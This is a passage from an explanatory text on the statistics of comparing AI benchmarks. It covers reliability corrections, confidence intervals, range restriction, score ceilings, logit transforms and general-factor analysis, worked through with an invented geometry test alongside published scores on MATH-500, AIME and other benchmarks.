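The same limitation can affect a reliability coefficient. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, calculates Cronbach's alpha for two models, with repeated runs in place of questions. A high value then means that a model tends to get the same questions right each time, but not that a different set of questions would rank models the same way.

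The most direct way to measure both kinds of error is to compare two exams from the same source. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* gives scores for thirteen models on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the two sets correlate at 0.97. Under the binomial formula, the limit for these models would be about 0.91, even if both exams measured exactly the same skill. The difference could be due to chance or to some scores being averages over several runs, but it is also consistent with the binomial formula overestimating the error. These models also range from 19% to nearly 100% on AIME 2025, a much wider spread than in the invented example, so reliability should be higher.

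Test designers can also reduce error by matching questions to each model's level, since a question that a model is almost certain to pass or fail provides little information. When Hofmann and colleagues did this with ten questions per benchmark, their measure of score fluctuation during training was 10.7, compared with 28.3 under an earlier selection method.

### Limits of the correction

A corrected correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate if neither had random error. Schumacker lists several cautions from a 1996 article by P. M. Muchinsky: the correction doesn't make the tests better, corrected values aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones, and they aren't suitable for significance tests. An author who reports 0.93 for the geometry test should therefore also report the observed 0.75 and both reliabilities.

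The formula can also produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. If AIME's reliability were 0.60, the corrected correlation in the invented example would be 0.75 / √(0.60 × 0.90), or 1.02. Schumacker advises reporting such values as 1.0 and takes them as a sign that the errors aren't random. An underestimated reliability or a small sample can also produce them. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in language models, also caps corrected values at 1. It corrects only the human correlations, because it has no equivalent measure of reliability for the language model. Its results become sensitive to the reliability estimates for short subscales, some of which have only two questions.

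Despite these problems, the corrected correlation is the right one to use when judging whether two tests measure the same trait. The statistician Karl Jöreskog, whom Schumacker quotes, wrote that when a corrected coefficient is close to 1, the experimenter concludes that both tests measure the same trait. Anyone who claims that a benchmark measures a distinct skill needs to show that the corrected correlation, not just the observed one, is clearly below 1.

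### How precise a correlation from twelve models is

Besides lowering the correlation, chance affects which models happen to be in the sample. The usual confidence interval for r uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.75, Fisher's z is 0.973. With twelve models the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.32 to 1.63. Converting back gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.93 for r, and 0.10 to 0.86 for R².

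| Comparison | Models | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented geometry test with AIME | 12 | 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.93 |
| Invented geometry test with MATH-500 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| MATH-500 with Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0.49 | −0.16 to 0.84 |
| AIME 2025 with Humanity's Last Exam | 13 | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.96 |

So the geometry test's correlation with AIME could be well below or well above Sha and Zhao's cut-off of 0.7. Correcting the ends of the interval for random error, using the first pair of reliabilities, gives a range from 0.38 to more than 1. The twelve models' scores are consistent with the two tests measuring the same skill or having little in common. Testing about 50 independent models would narrow the uncorrected interval to 0.60–0.85.

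The last two rows come from the *SKYLENAGE Technical Report*. The exam's correlations with MATH-500 (0.49) and AIME 2025 (0.87) have overlapping intervals, but the overlap doesn't establish whether the correlations differ, because both involve the same exam and mostly the same models. A test that accounts for this, applied to the eleven models with all three scores, gives p ≈ 0.06. AIME 2025 probably agrees better with the exam than MATH-500 does, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two correlations alone.

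*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of tests of how well models judge their own answers, reports a rank correlation of 0.64 with MMLU across eight models. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93, and the paper does not claim external validity for its overall score.

### Models from the same family

Fisher's interval assumes that the models are independent, but they rarely are. Developers release several sizes of one model, train new versions from old ones, and use one model's answers to train another. Related models tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they often lie on the same side of the regression line. The models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested include a 1.5-billion-parameter model and nine further-trained versions of it. These ten add far less information to a scatter plot than ten unrelated models would.

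A rough way to adjust for this is to calculate an effective number of models:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

Here m is the number of models per family and c is the correlation between members of a family, once the overall trend is removed. The formula was derived for averages, so it is only a guide for correlations. If the twelve invented models came from four families of three, with c = 0.5, the effective n would be 6. The 95% interval for the geometry test's correlation with AIME would then run from −0.16 to 0.97.

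Resampling by family avoids having to guess c. With four families, a researcher draws four at random, allowing repeats, and includes every model from each family drawn. A family drawn twice counts twice. The researcher calculates r for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because models from the same family enter or leave the sample together, the interval reflects the similarity within families. But four families allow only 35 different combinations, so the interval will be crude. A simpler check is to recalculate r with one family left out at a time.

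Leaving out one model family can change a correlation considerably. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models from four families on 15 benchmarks. The models' scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 correlate at r = 0.64, but leaving out one family at a time gives values from 0.56 to 0.85 (R² from 0.31 to 0.72). The highest value comes from removing the three DeepSeek models, mostly because the largest of them has by far the best AIME score but is only average on MATH-500. The four families also aren't independent. The three DeepSeek models are retrained Qwen models, and six others belong to the Qwen family, so nine of the eleven share an origin.

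Filling in missing scores makes the problem worse. *The Metacognitive Probe* used some models' family and general capability to estimate their results on four other benchmarks, and acknowledges that this raises the correlations by construction.

### How closely accepted mathematics tests agree

Even with a good estimate of random error, an R² of 0.56 is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly established mathematics tests correlate with each other. If two established tests correlate no more strongly with each other than the new test does with either of them, its moderate correlation with them is not evidence that it measures a new skill.

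Qian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They report τ = 0.65 between MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so, ignoring ties, the two tests rank about five pairs in six in the same order. For MATH-500 and AMC, an easier contest than AIME, τ is 0.88. For OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two large collections of olympiad-style problems, it is 0.99.

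Random error probably explains part of this difference. The eleven AIME scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with a single run of 30 questions. OlympiadBench and OmniMath have many more questions. AIME 2024 has the lowest average agreement with the other four mathematics tests, at 0.66, but the bootstrap interval for that average is 0.39 to 0.88.

The figures have other weaknesses. The published scores of the eleven models give a τ of about 0.51 for MATH-500 and AIME 2024, not 0.65. The seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 in Qian and colleagues' tests but averaged 52.3% in those by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Qian and colleagues may have cut off some of the model's longer solutions by limiting answers to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), half the limit in the other study.

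*MathArena*, a larger comparison, found rank correlations above 0.80 and concluded that results from one competition generalize well to similar ones. The ordinary correlation between AIME and HMMT, calculated from the published scores of 51 models, is 0.95 (R² = 0.91). Many of those models are related, so the usual confidence interval of 0.92 to 0.97 is too narrow. The models also range from almost no correct answers to almost all, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

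The two comparisons therefore suggest different conclusions about the invented geometry test. Its correlation of 0.75 with AIME is higher than MATH-500's 0.64 in the data from *Benchmark²*, and its τ of 0.50 is close to the recalculated 0.51. By that standard, the geometry test is an ordinary mathematics test. It looks more unusual when compared with the 0.95 between AIME and HMMT. Its developers could get a fairer comparison by running HMMT on the same twelve models. If AIME and HMMT also correlated at about 0.75 on those models, the geometry test's result would need no special explanation.

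## How the choice of models and score ceilings change R-squared

R² depends on the models in the plot as much as on the two tests. In the invented example, the regression line's prediction of a model's geometry score is off by about 10.5 points on average. Errors of that size are large compared with the real differences among models of similar strength, but small compared with the differences among models that range from very weak to very strong, so the wider range gives a higher R².

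### Range restriction

Psychologists call the first case range restriction. Entrance exams, for example, often predict university grades poorly among admitted students, partly because the university turned away everyone with a low score.

The effect follows from the definition of R² as the proportion of variance that the regression line accounts for. The invented geometry scores have a variance of 251, of which the line accounts for 141 and the residuals for 110. The line's 141 equals the slope squared times the variance of the AIME scores, so it would quadruple to 564 for a set of models with twice the SD on AIME. The residual variance would stay at 110, and R² would rise from 0.56 to 564/674, or 0.84, on the same questions. Halving the SD would lower R² to 0.24.

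The general formula is:

r′ = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here U is the new standard deviation on the horizontal axis divided by the old one. With r = 0.75 and U = 2, r′ is 1.5/√2.6875, or 0.915, so the new R-squared is 0.84.

The formula assumes that the same straight line fits the new range, that the scatter around the line is equally wide throughout, and that the author selected models by their scores on the horizontal axis. If the author selected them by fame or release date, the formula is only approximate. R² is also limited because scores can only spread between 0 and 100%. Models spread evenly over that range on AIME would have an SD of about 29 points, which gives an R² of 0.78. For R² to reach 0.84, most of the models would have to score near either 0% or 100%.

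A wider spread also makes both tests more reliable. If the SD of the true AIME scores doubles, their variance rises from 225 to 900 while the error variance stays at 83, so reliability goes from 0.73 to 0.92. Correcting a correlation for random error therefore requires reliabilities from the same group of models as the correlation.

### Weak models and leading models

Most authors test the models they can afford or that readers will look for, without considering how the choice affects R². For example, the geometry test's developers might add two small, old models that score 2% and 4% on AIME and 10% and 13% on the geometry test, or they might test only the six strongest models.

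| Models in the invented plot | AIME range | R² | SD of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six strongest on AIME | 62–87% | 0.20 | 11.7 |
| All twelve | 32–87% | 0.56 | 10.5 |
| All twelve plus two weak ones | 2–87% | 0.77 | 9.6 |

The typical prediction error is about the same size in all three rows. Yet an author who had only the first row might claim that the test measures a largely new skill, while an author who had only the last might worry that the test is redundant.

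*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is an example with a very wide range of models. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote mathematics questions for each other and criticized the answers. Their scores correlate with AIME 2025 at ρ = 0.85. But the models fall into three tiers: four leading models, three smaller or older ones, and GPT-3.5 in last place. A ranking that got only these tiers right and ordered the models within each tier at random would have an average ρ of 0.83. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the method can distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but almost no evidence that it ranks the leading four in the same order as AIME.

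Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that there is no standard way to choose the models. A later version of their work, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covers more than 40 benchmarks and shows that such choices can significantly change the measured agreement. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites their advice to use at least ten models with a range of performance levels, and uses fifteen, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol, including close pairs such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. A wide range is sensible for checking whether a scoring method works, but it is less helpful for a claim about a distinct skill, because even tests of different skills tend to correlate highly across such a range.

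Changing the models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, among 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, although the correlation within the 188 stays at about −0.63 after controlling for size. Range restriction can't explain the reversal, since r′ always has the same sign as r. The well-known models must differ from the rest in more than the spread of their scores, perhaps because of how their developers trained them.

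### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling effect when most models score near the maximum, and a floor effect when most score near zero. In both cases, large differences in skill produce small differences in score.

The MATH-500 figures in the *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* are a clear case. Ten extra points on Humanity's Last Exam correspond to 28 points on AIME 2025 but only 2.7 points on MATH-500. For a model that scores 95% on 500 questions, the sampling error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 point. Even the 2.7 depends heavily on the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick. Without it, the published scores give 1.3 points, and R² falls from 0.26 to 0.13. (The report's own R² is 0.24.)

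Sampling error explains only part of the scatter. If it were the only source, R² would still be about 0.8. The residuals have an SD of about 3.5 points, and differences in how evaluators run the test could easily produce errors of that size. GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH-500 according to Artificial Analysis but 96.0% in Vals AI's *MATH 500*. That 3.4-point gap is larger than the gap between first and sixteenth place in the Vals AI table, but it would be negligible on a test with scores from 20% to 100%.

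Ceilings also lower correlations outside mathematics. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares standard benchmarks with a test of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The correlations are relatively low on the test's chat portion, where every model scores between 90% and 95%.

It can be hard to avoid both a ceiling and a floor. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) tries different pass marks on ALE-Bench, a programming-contest benchmark. With the pass mark at the contest winner's level, 89% of the 46 models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every task. A pass mark low enough to separate those models leaves the ten best later models tied. Continuous scores with room above the reference level rank the models in both groups.

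A ceiling probably also lowers the invented geometry test's R² of 0.36 with MATH-500. In Vals AI's tables, nearly all real models with AIME scores between 32% and 87% score between 87% and 95% on MATH-500. Suppose the twelve invented models average 92% on MATH-500, with an SD of 3 points. Sampling error then accounts for about 1.5 of the total variance of 9, so MATH-500's reliability is 0.84. Correcting for this and for the geometry test's reliability of 0.90 raises R² to 0.48. If differences in set-up add another error with an SD of 1.5 points, the corrected R² is 0.68. The 64% of variance that MATH-500 does not explain is therefore poor evidence that the geometry test measures something new.

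### Where MATH-500 and AIME stand now

Vals AI has stopped running MATH-500 on new models because scores are saturated, meaning too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Gemini 3 Pro leads the final table, from January 2026, with 96.4%. Vals AI has also closed its AIME table, where the top twelve models score between 95.4% and 98.1%, a difference of less than two questions out of 60.

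The three best AIME 2025 scores at Artificial Analysis are within two points of each other. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company has also replaced three saturated benchmarks in its own evaluations, and suggests that some models may have seen the questions in training. A new set of AIME questions still leaves the best models little room to score higher. In November 2026, the public tracker *AIME 2026* listed 35 models, with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%.

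Anyone who regresses a new benchmark on MATH-500 today will therefore often find no published scores for the newest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it warns that developers may omit a score for reasons other than saturation. Running those models on MATH-500 would probably produce scores within a few percentage points of each other, leaving one or two weaker models to determine the slope. Leading models' AIME scores are now similarly close together. Both tests can still separate small or older models.

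### Curved relations between easy and hard tests

The R² between two tests of the same skill can also be low because one is much harder than the other. Vals AI's tables show this for MATH-500 and AIME (the 2024 and 2025 exams combined).

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.6 Mini | 25.4 | 0.4 |
| Jamba 1.6 Large | 54.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.2 | 25.2 |
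| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | 93.0 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 95.4 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4 | 96.7 |

MATH-500 rises by 29 points between the first two models, while AIME doesn't change. Between the last three, MATH-500 rises by 3.4 points and AIME by 52. A straight line can't fit both patterns, and across the 53 models in both tables it gives an R² of only 0.60.

The range formula fails here too. Removing the weakest model, Jamba 1.6 Mini, raises R² to 0.73, although the formula predicts a fall because the range narrows. R² rises because that model is far from the line that fits the others. Adding a very weak model can therefore lower R² as well as raise it.

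Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The curve is nearly flat far above or below that point. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is more capable. When two benchmarks have very different values of D, one curve is flat where the other is steep.

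### Comparing the remedies

The logit transformation straightens the S-curve. It replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, this equals α(C − D). If both tests depend on the same C, their transformed scores lie on a straight line, even if the tests differ in difficulty. Spearman's ρ is a simpler remedy because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

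The following values come from Vals AI's published scores on MATH-500 and AIME:

| Models | R², raw scores | Spearman's ρ | R², logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Without Jamba 1.6 Mini | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 16 best on MATH-500 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Over the full range, both remedies work well. Using logits raises R² by 0.26, and removing one weak model no longer makes much difference. The raw R² was as low as 0.60 mostly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, not because they measure partly distinct skills.

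Both methods help much less with the 16 best models. Those models' scores span only 13 of MATH-500's 500 questions, so chance affects their order, and neither method can recover information that isn't in the scores. Kendall's τ depends only on order, so a test's difficulty can lower it only by pushing scores so close together that ties and chance change the ranking. This is a reason to doubt the explanation in *Benchmark²*, which attributes AIME 2024's moderate Kendall correlations with other mathematics tests (0.62 to 0.71) to AIME's difficulty.

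Logits are also undefined for scores of 0 or 100%, so researchers have to adjust those scores first. They also magnify errors near the ends of the scale. On a 500-question test, one more correct answer moves the logit about fifty times as much at 99.4% as at 50%. The formula assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%, but as Ho and colleagues note, errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%.

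A stricter remedy is to leave out saturated tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, excludes those with unreliable model rankings. This avoids mistaking a low R-squared caused by a score ceiling for evidence that a test measures something new. But it can discard useful tests, because saturation also depends on which models are compared. MATH-500 separates the two Jamba models by 29 points, while AIME doesn't separate them at all. Averaging a saturated test with others doesn't solve the problem either. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that close comparisons near the ceiling still need tests that distinguish the leading models.

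Authors who want a numerical rule could use the saturation index by Akhtar and colleagues, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes:

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

Δ is the gap between the scores of the top models, usually the top five, and SE is its standard error. An index near 1 means that chance could account for the whole gap. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The index covers only the top models, so a regression on mid-range models needs a separate check.

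The simplest remedy is to report the score range beside R². This doesn't correct R², but it helps readers spot a ceiling and estimate what R² would be for a different set of models. For the invented test, the developers could report r = 0.75 with AIME for twelve models that score between 32% and 87%, with an SD of 17.6 points and a residual SD of about 10.5 points. The residual SD is the most useful addition because it stays much the same when the mix of models changes, as long as the relation is roughly linear.

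## Overall model strength as a common cause

Stronger models do better on almost every test, so scores on different tests tend to correlate. Choosing models of similar strength reduces this correlation but rarely removes it. To interpret a moderate R², an author therefore needs to know how large it would be if overall model strength were the only thing affecting scores on both tests.

### The correlation that general strength produces

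Write each model's scores on two tests as sums of three parts:

x = aG + s + e and y = bG + t + f

G is the model's general strength, s and t are the skills specific to each test, and e and f are random errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, put x, y and G on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the specific skills and the errors are unrelated to G and to each other. Then a is the first test's correlation with general strength, and b is the second's. Multiply x by y and average over the models, and every term except abG² averages to zero, so:

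r = ab

In the invented example, suppose that AIME correlates with general strength at 0.90 and the geometry test correlates with it at 0.85. If the tests share nothing else, their expected correlation is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The observed r is 0.75, so general strength alone could produce the whole R² of 0.56. A history exam that also correlated with general strength at 0.85 would have the same expected correlation with AIME, so the R² is not evidence of anything specific to mathematics. General strength could also explain the geometry test's correlation of 0.60 with MATH-500 if MATH-500 correlates with general strength at about 0.71.

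Squaring a and b gives the share of each test's variance that comes from general strength. Subtracting the KR-20 reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.94 from 1 gives the share that comes from random error, which is 13% for the first test and 6% for the second.

| Source of variance (invented example) | AIME | Geometry test |
|---|---|---|
| General strength | 81% | 72% |
| Random error | 13% | 6% |
| Everything else | 6% | 22% |

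(The lower reliability estimates for AIME, 0.73 and 0.77, don't fit here, because they leave less than 81% of the variance for real differences of any kind.)

AIME scores leave 44% of the variance in the geometry scores unexplained. On these figures, a geometric skill separate from general strength could account for at most half of that, or 22% of the variance. Answer format or training exposure could also account for some of that 22%.

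### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two tests after removing a third variable from both. To calculate it, regress each test on the third variable and correlate the two sets of residuals. With a single control variable there is a shortcut:

partial r = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

For the invented tests, the partial correlation is (0.75 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about −0.07. Models that do better on AIME than their general strength predicts do no better than predicted on the geometry test. If both tests drew on a mathematical skill beyond general strength, the partial correlation should be positive.

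With only twelve models, the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.56, so the data don't rule out a shared mathematical skill. The result also depends heavily on a and b, the two tests' correlations with general strength. If they were 0.80 and 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.38.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations for a similar reason. It fine-tunes language models on one dataset and tests them on several others. Models that do better on the training task tend to do better on the other tests too, which would make scores on any two of those tests correlate. The paper therefore subtracts from each test score the score predicted by performance on the training task, then correlates the remainders.

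### Evidence for a general factor

The calculation above assumes that general strength exists and affects most tests. In 1904 Spearman also noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlated positively. He proposed that the tests shared one general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across them. In people, the first component of a set of tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

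Researchers look for a dimension shared across tests in two main ways. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variance that belongs to only one test, including random error, so the shares of variance from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

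Kearns reviews two early studies of language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and identified three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A year later Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one factor that affected every test, with an average correlation of 0.73.

More recent studies also found one dominant dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues used the published scores of 156 models. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues ran 65 models themselves, all with the same software (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026). Krakauer collected complete scores for 19 models.

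| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

If one factor accounts for 75% of the variance, a typical test correlates with it at √0.75, or about 0.87. Two typical tests should then correlate with each other at √0.75 × √0.75, or 0.75. The geometry test's correlation with AIME is also 0.75, which would not be unusual for two tests of quite different subjects in the collection that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed.

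Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests or two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The invented geometry test's Spearman correlation with AIME is also 0.68, which is typical for benchmarks from different categories. The comparison is rough because some of Epoch AI's pairs have only five models in common. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations.

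The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is some evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the gap is small. A single correlation of 0.75 could easily belong to either group.

### What a single factor leaves out

General strength explains only part of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a component analysis of a large collection of benchmark scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark. The second is much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models score highly on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five are all Anthropic's Claude models and GPT-5 is at the bottom, so Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness".

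Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with averages from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because similar models usually have similar general strength.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave each model a single capability number. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, that number predicted the scores with an average R² of 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

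There is also some evidence that mathematical ability varies separately from general strength. Krumdick and colleagues found up to three components larger than chance would produce. They then predicted models' performance on tasks from their answers to a small set of questions, using either a single ability or a general ability plus others. With 128 questions, the second method had a smaller error on every task they compared, and its advantage on MATH was larger than with 16 questions. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-MATH-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, and including the additional abilities greatly reduced the prediction error for it.

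An author who tests only general-purpose models may miss a skill like this. Developers of such models usually improve mathematics along with everything else, so the twelve invented models could show a partial correlation near zero even if mathematical skill can vary separately from overall strength. Including a few specialist models would make that separate variation easier to detect.

### Whether the factor is just model size

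The general factor might simply reflect model size. Kearns examined this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average Spearman correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's scores from the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in its network). The average correlation between the residuals was lower, at 0.48.

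Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between subtasks, but not most of it. Parameter count explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in subtask scores. It is a crude measure of strength because models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, and these influence the scores, with some error. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first relates mainly to counting and simple parsing, the second to tasks such as judging causes and spotting sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the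 dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was a stand-in for size.

A comparison in the thesis casts doubt on this conclusion. Besides adding size, the structured model transforms the scores with a formula much like the logit. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as with size included. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size made little difference.

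The three factors still correlate with model size, with R² values between 0.38 and 0.55. Kearns lets the factors correlate with each other, so those correlations may reflect general strength.

The structured model may have one practical advantage, which is lower error when predicting scores on subtasks left out of the analysis. Kearns found that its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

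### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then became less dominant. The evidence comes from five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and HumanEval (coding). The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the next six months or so. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise, for example in code. The models within each period came out only months apart, so general progress over time can't explain much of the difference.

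However, each period has only seven models. Their average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which brings scores on the easier tests closer to the maximum and weakens correlations even if nobody specialises. Krakauer reports an even lower share, 64%, for models released after September 2024, but that figure is based on only four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, unrelated scores could easily produce a first component of that size.

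Krakauer calls the results provisional, and found no second component clearly larger than those in shuffled data. The general factor may well be weakening as developers specialise, but there is too little data to show this. Even so, an author who wants to control for general strength can't assume that a and b will stay the same from one generation of models to the next.

### One ability or many improved together

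In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

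Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds, because each new model beats its predecessor on most tests either way. In the contingent world, G stands for a developer's total effort on a model, and r = ab still holds. A high R² therefore doesn't prove that two skills are the same. If geometry and translation were entirely separate abilities, and a test of each correlated with total effort at 0.95, the two tests would correlate at 0.90, with an R² of 0.81, even though training a model in geometry would not improve its translations.

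Psychologists have argued over a similar question for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that psychometric g can exist without psychological g. If every test draws on a large sample of many small abilities, the samples will overlap and the tests will correlate.

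*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind benchmark scores, using answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 leaderboard models. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, six unrelated abilities did worst at 0.09. A single general factor scored 0.06, and the four structures with several related abilities scored 0.04 or 0.05. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, but only slightly better than six unrelated abilities. These results are good evidence that benchmarks overlap, but they don't show why. A factor that fits well could reflect a single ability or a shared history of improvement.

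Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that models carry out on their own, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if every improvement carried over to everything else. Epoch AI treats neither point as conclusive, because developers might still get broad improvements from such material.

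A more direct test would be a benchmark of something unusual that developers have not trained for. If models' scores on it still followed the general factor, the deep explanation would gain support. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample. A geometry test is a poor candidate, since mathematics is among the areas developers work on most.

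### Choosing a measure of general strength

The choice of how to measure general strength can determine the partial correlation between the geometry test and AIME. *SkillEval* (2026), a method for estimating language models' skill profiles, correlates models' estimated mastery of each skill with their accuracy on new questions that need the skill. The average partial correlation is 0.35 after controlling for overall accuracy, 0.135 after controlling for accuracy on each of five benchmarks, and 0.021 after controlling for accuracy on 38 subtasks. Even the 0.35 is weaker evidence than it appears, because randomly reassigned skill labels still gave 0.22.

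The Epoch Capabilities Index is an existing measure of overall model strength, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are inflated because the index is calculated partly from those same benchmarks.

Including the tests in the index also distorts their partial correlation. If the index were the average of just AIME and the geometry test, a model above the index on one test would have to be below it on the other, so the partial correlation would be −1 whatever the tests measured. More generally, if an index is the plain average of K tests with equal spreads and equal pairwise correlations, controlling for it leaves every pair with a partial correlation of −1/(K − 1).

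This affects one of Krakauer's main results. After removing the first component from the same five tests that produced it, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative values as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the component weights the five tests almost equally, and the formula for five tests gives −0.25, so the arithmetic alone would produce about this average without any trade-off.

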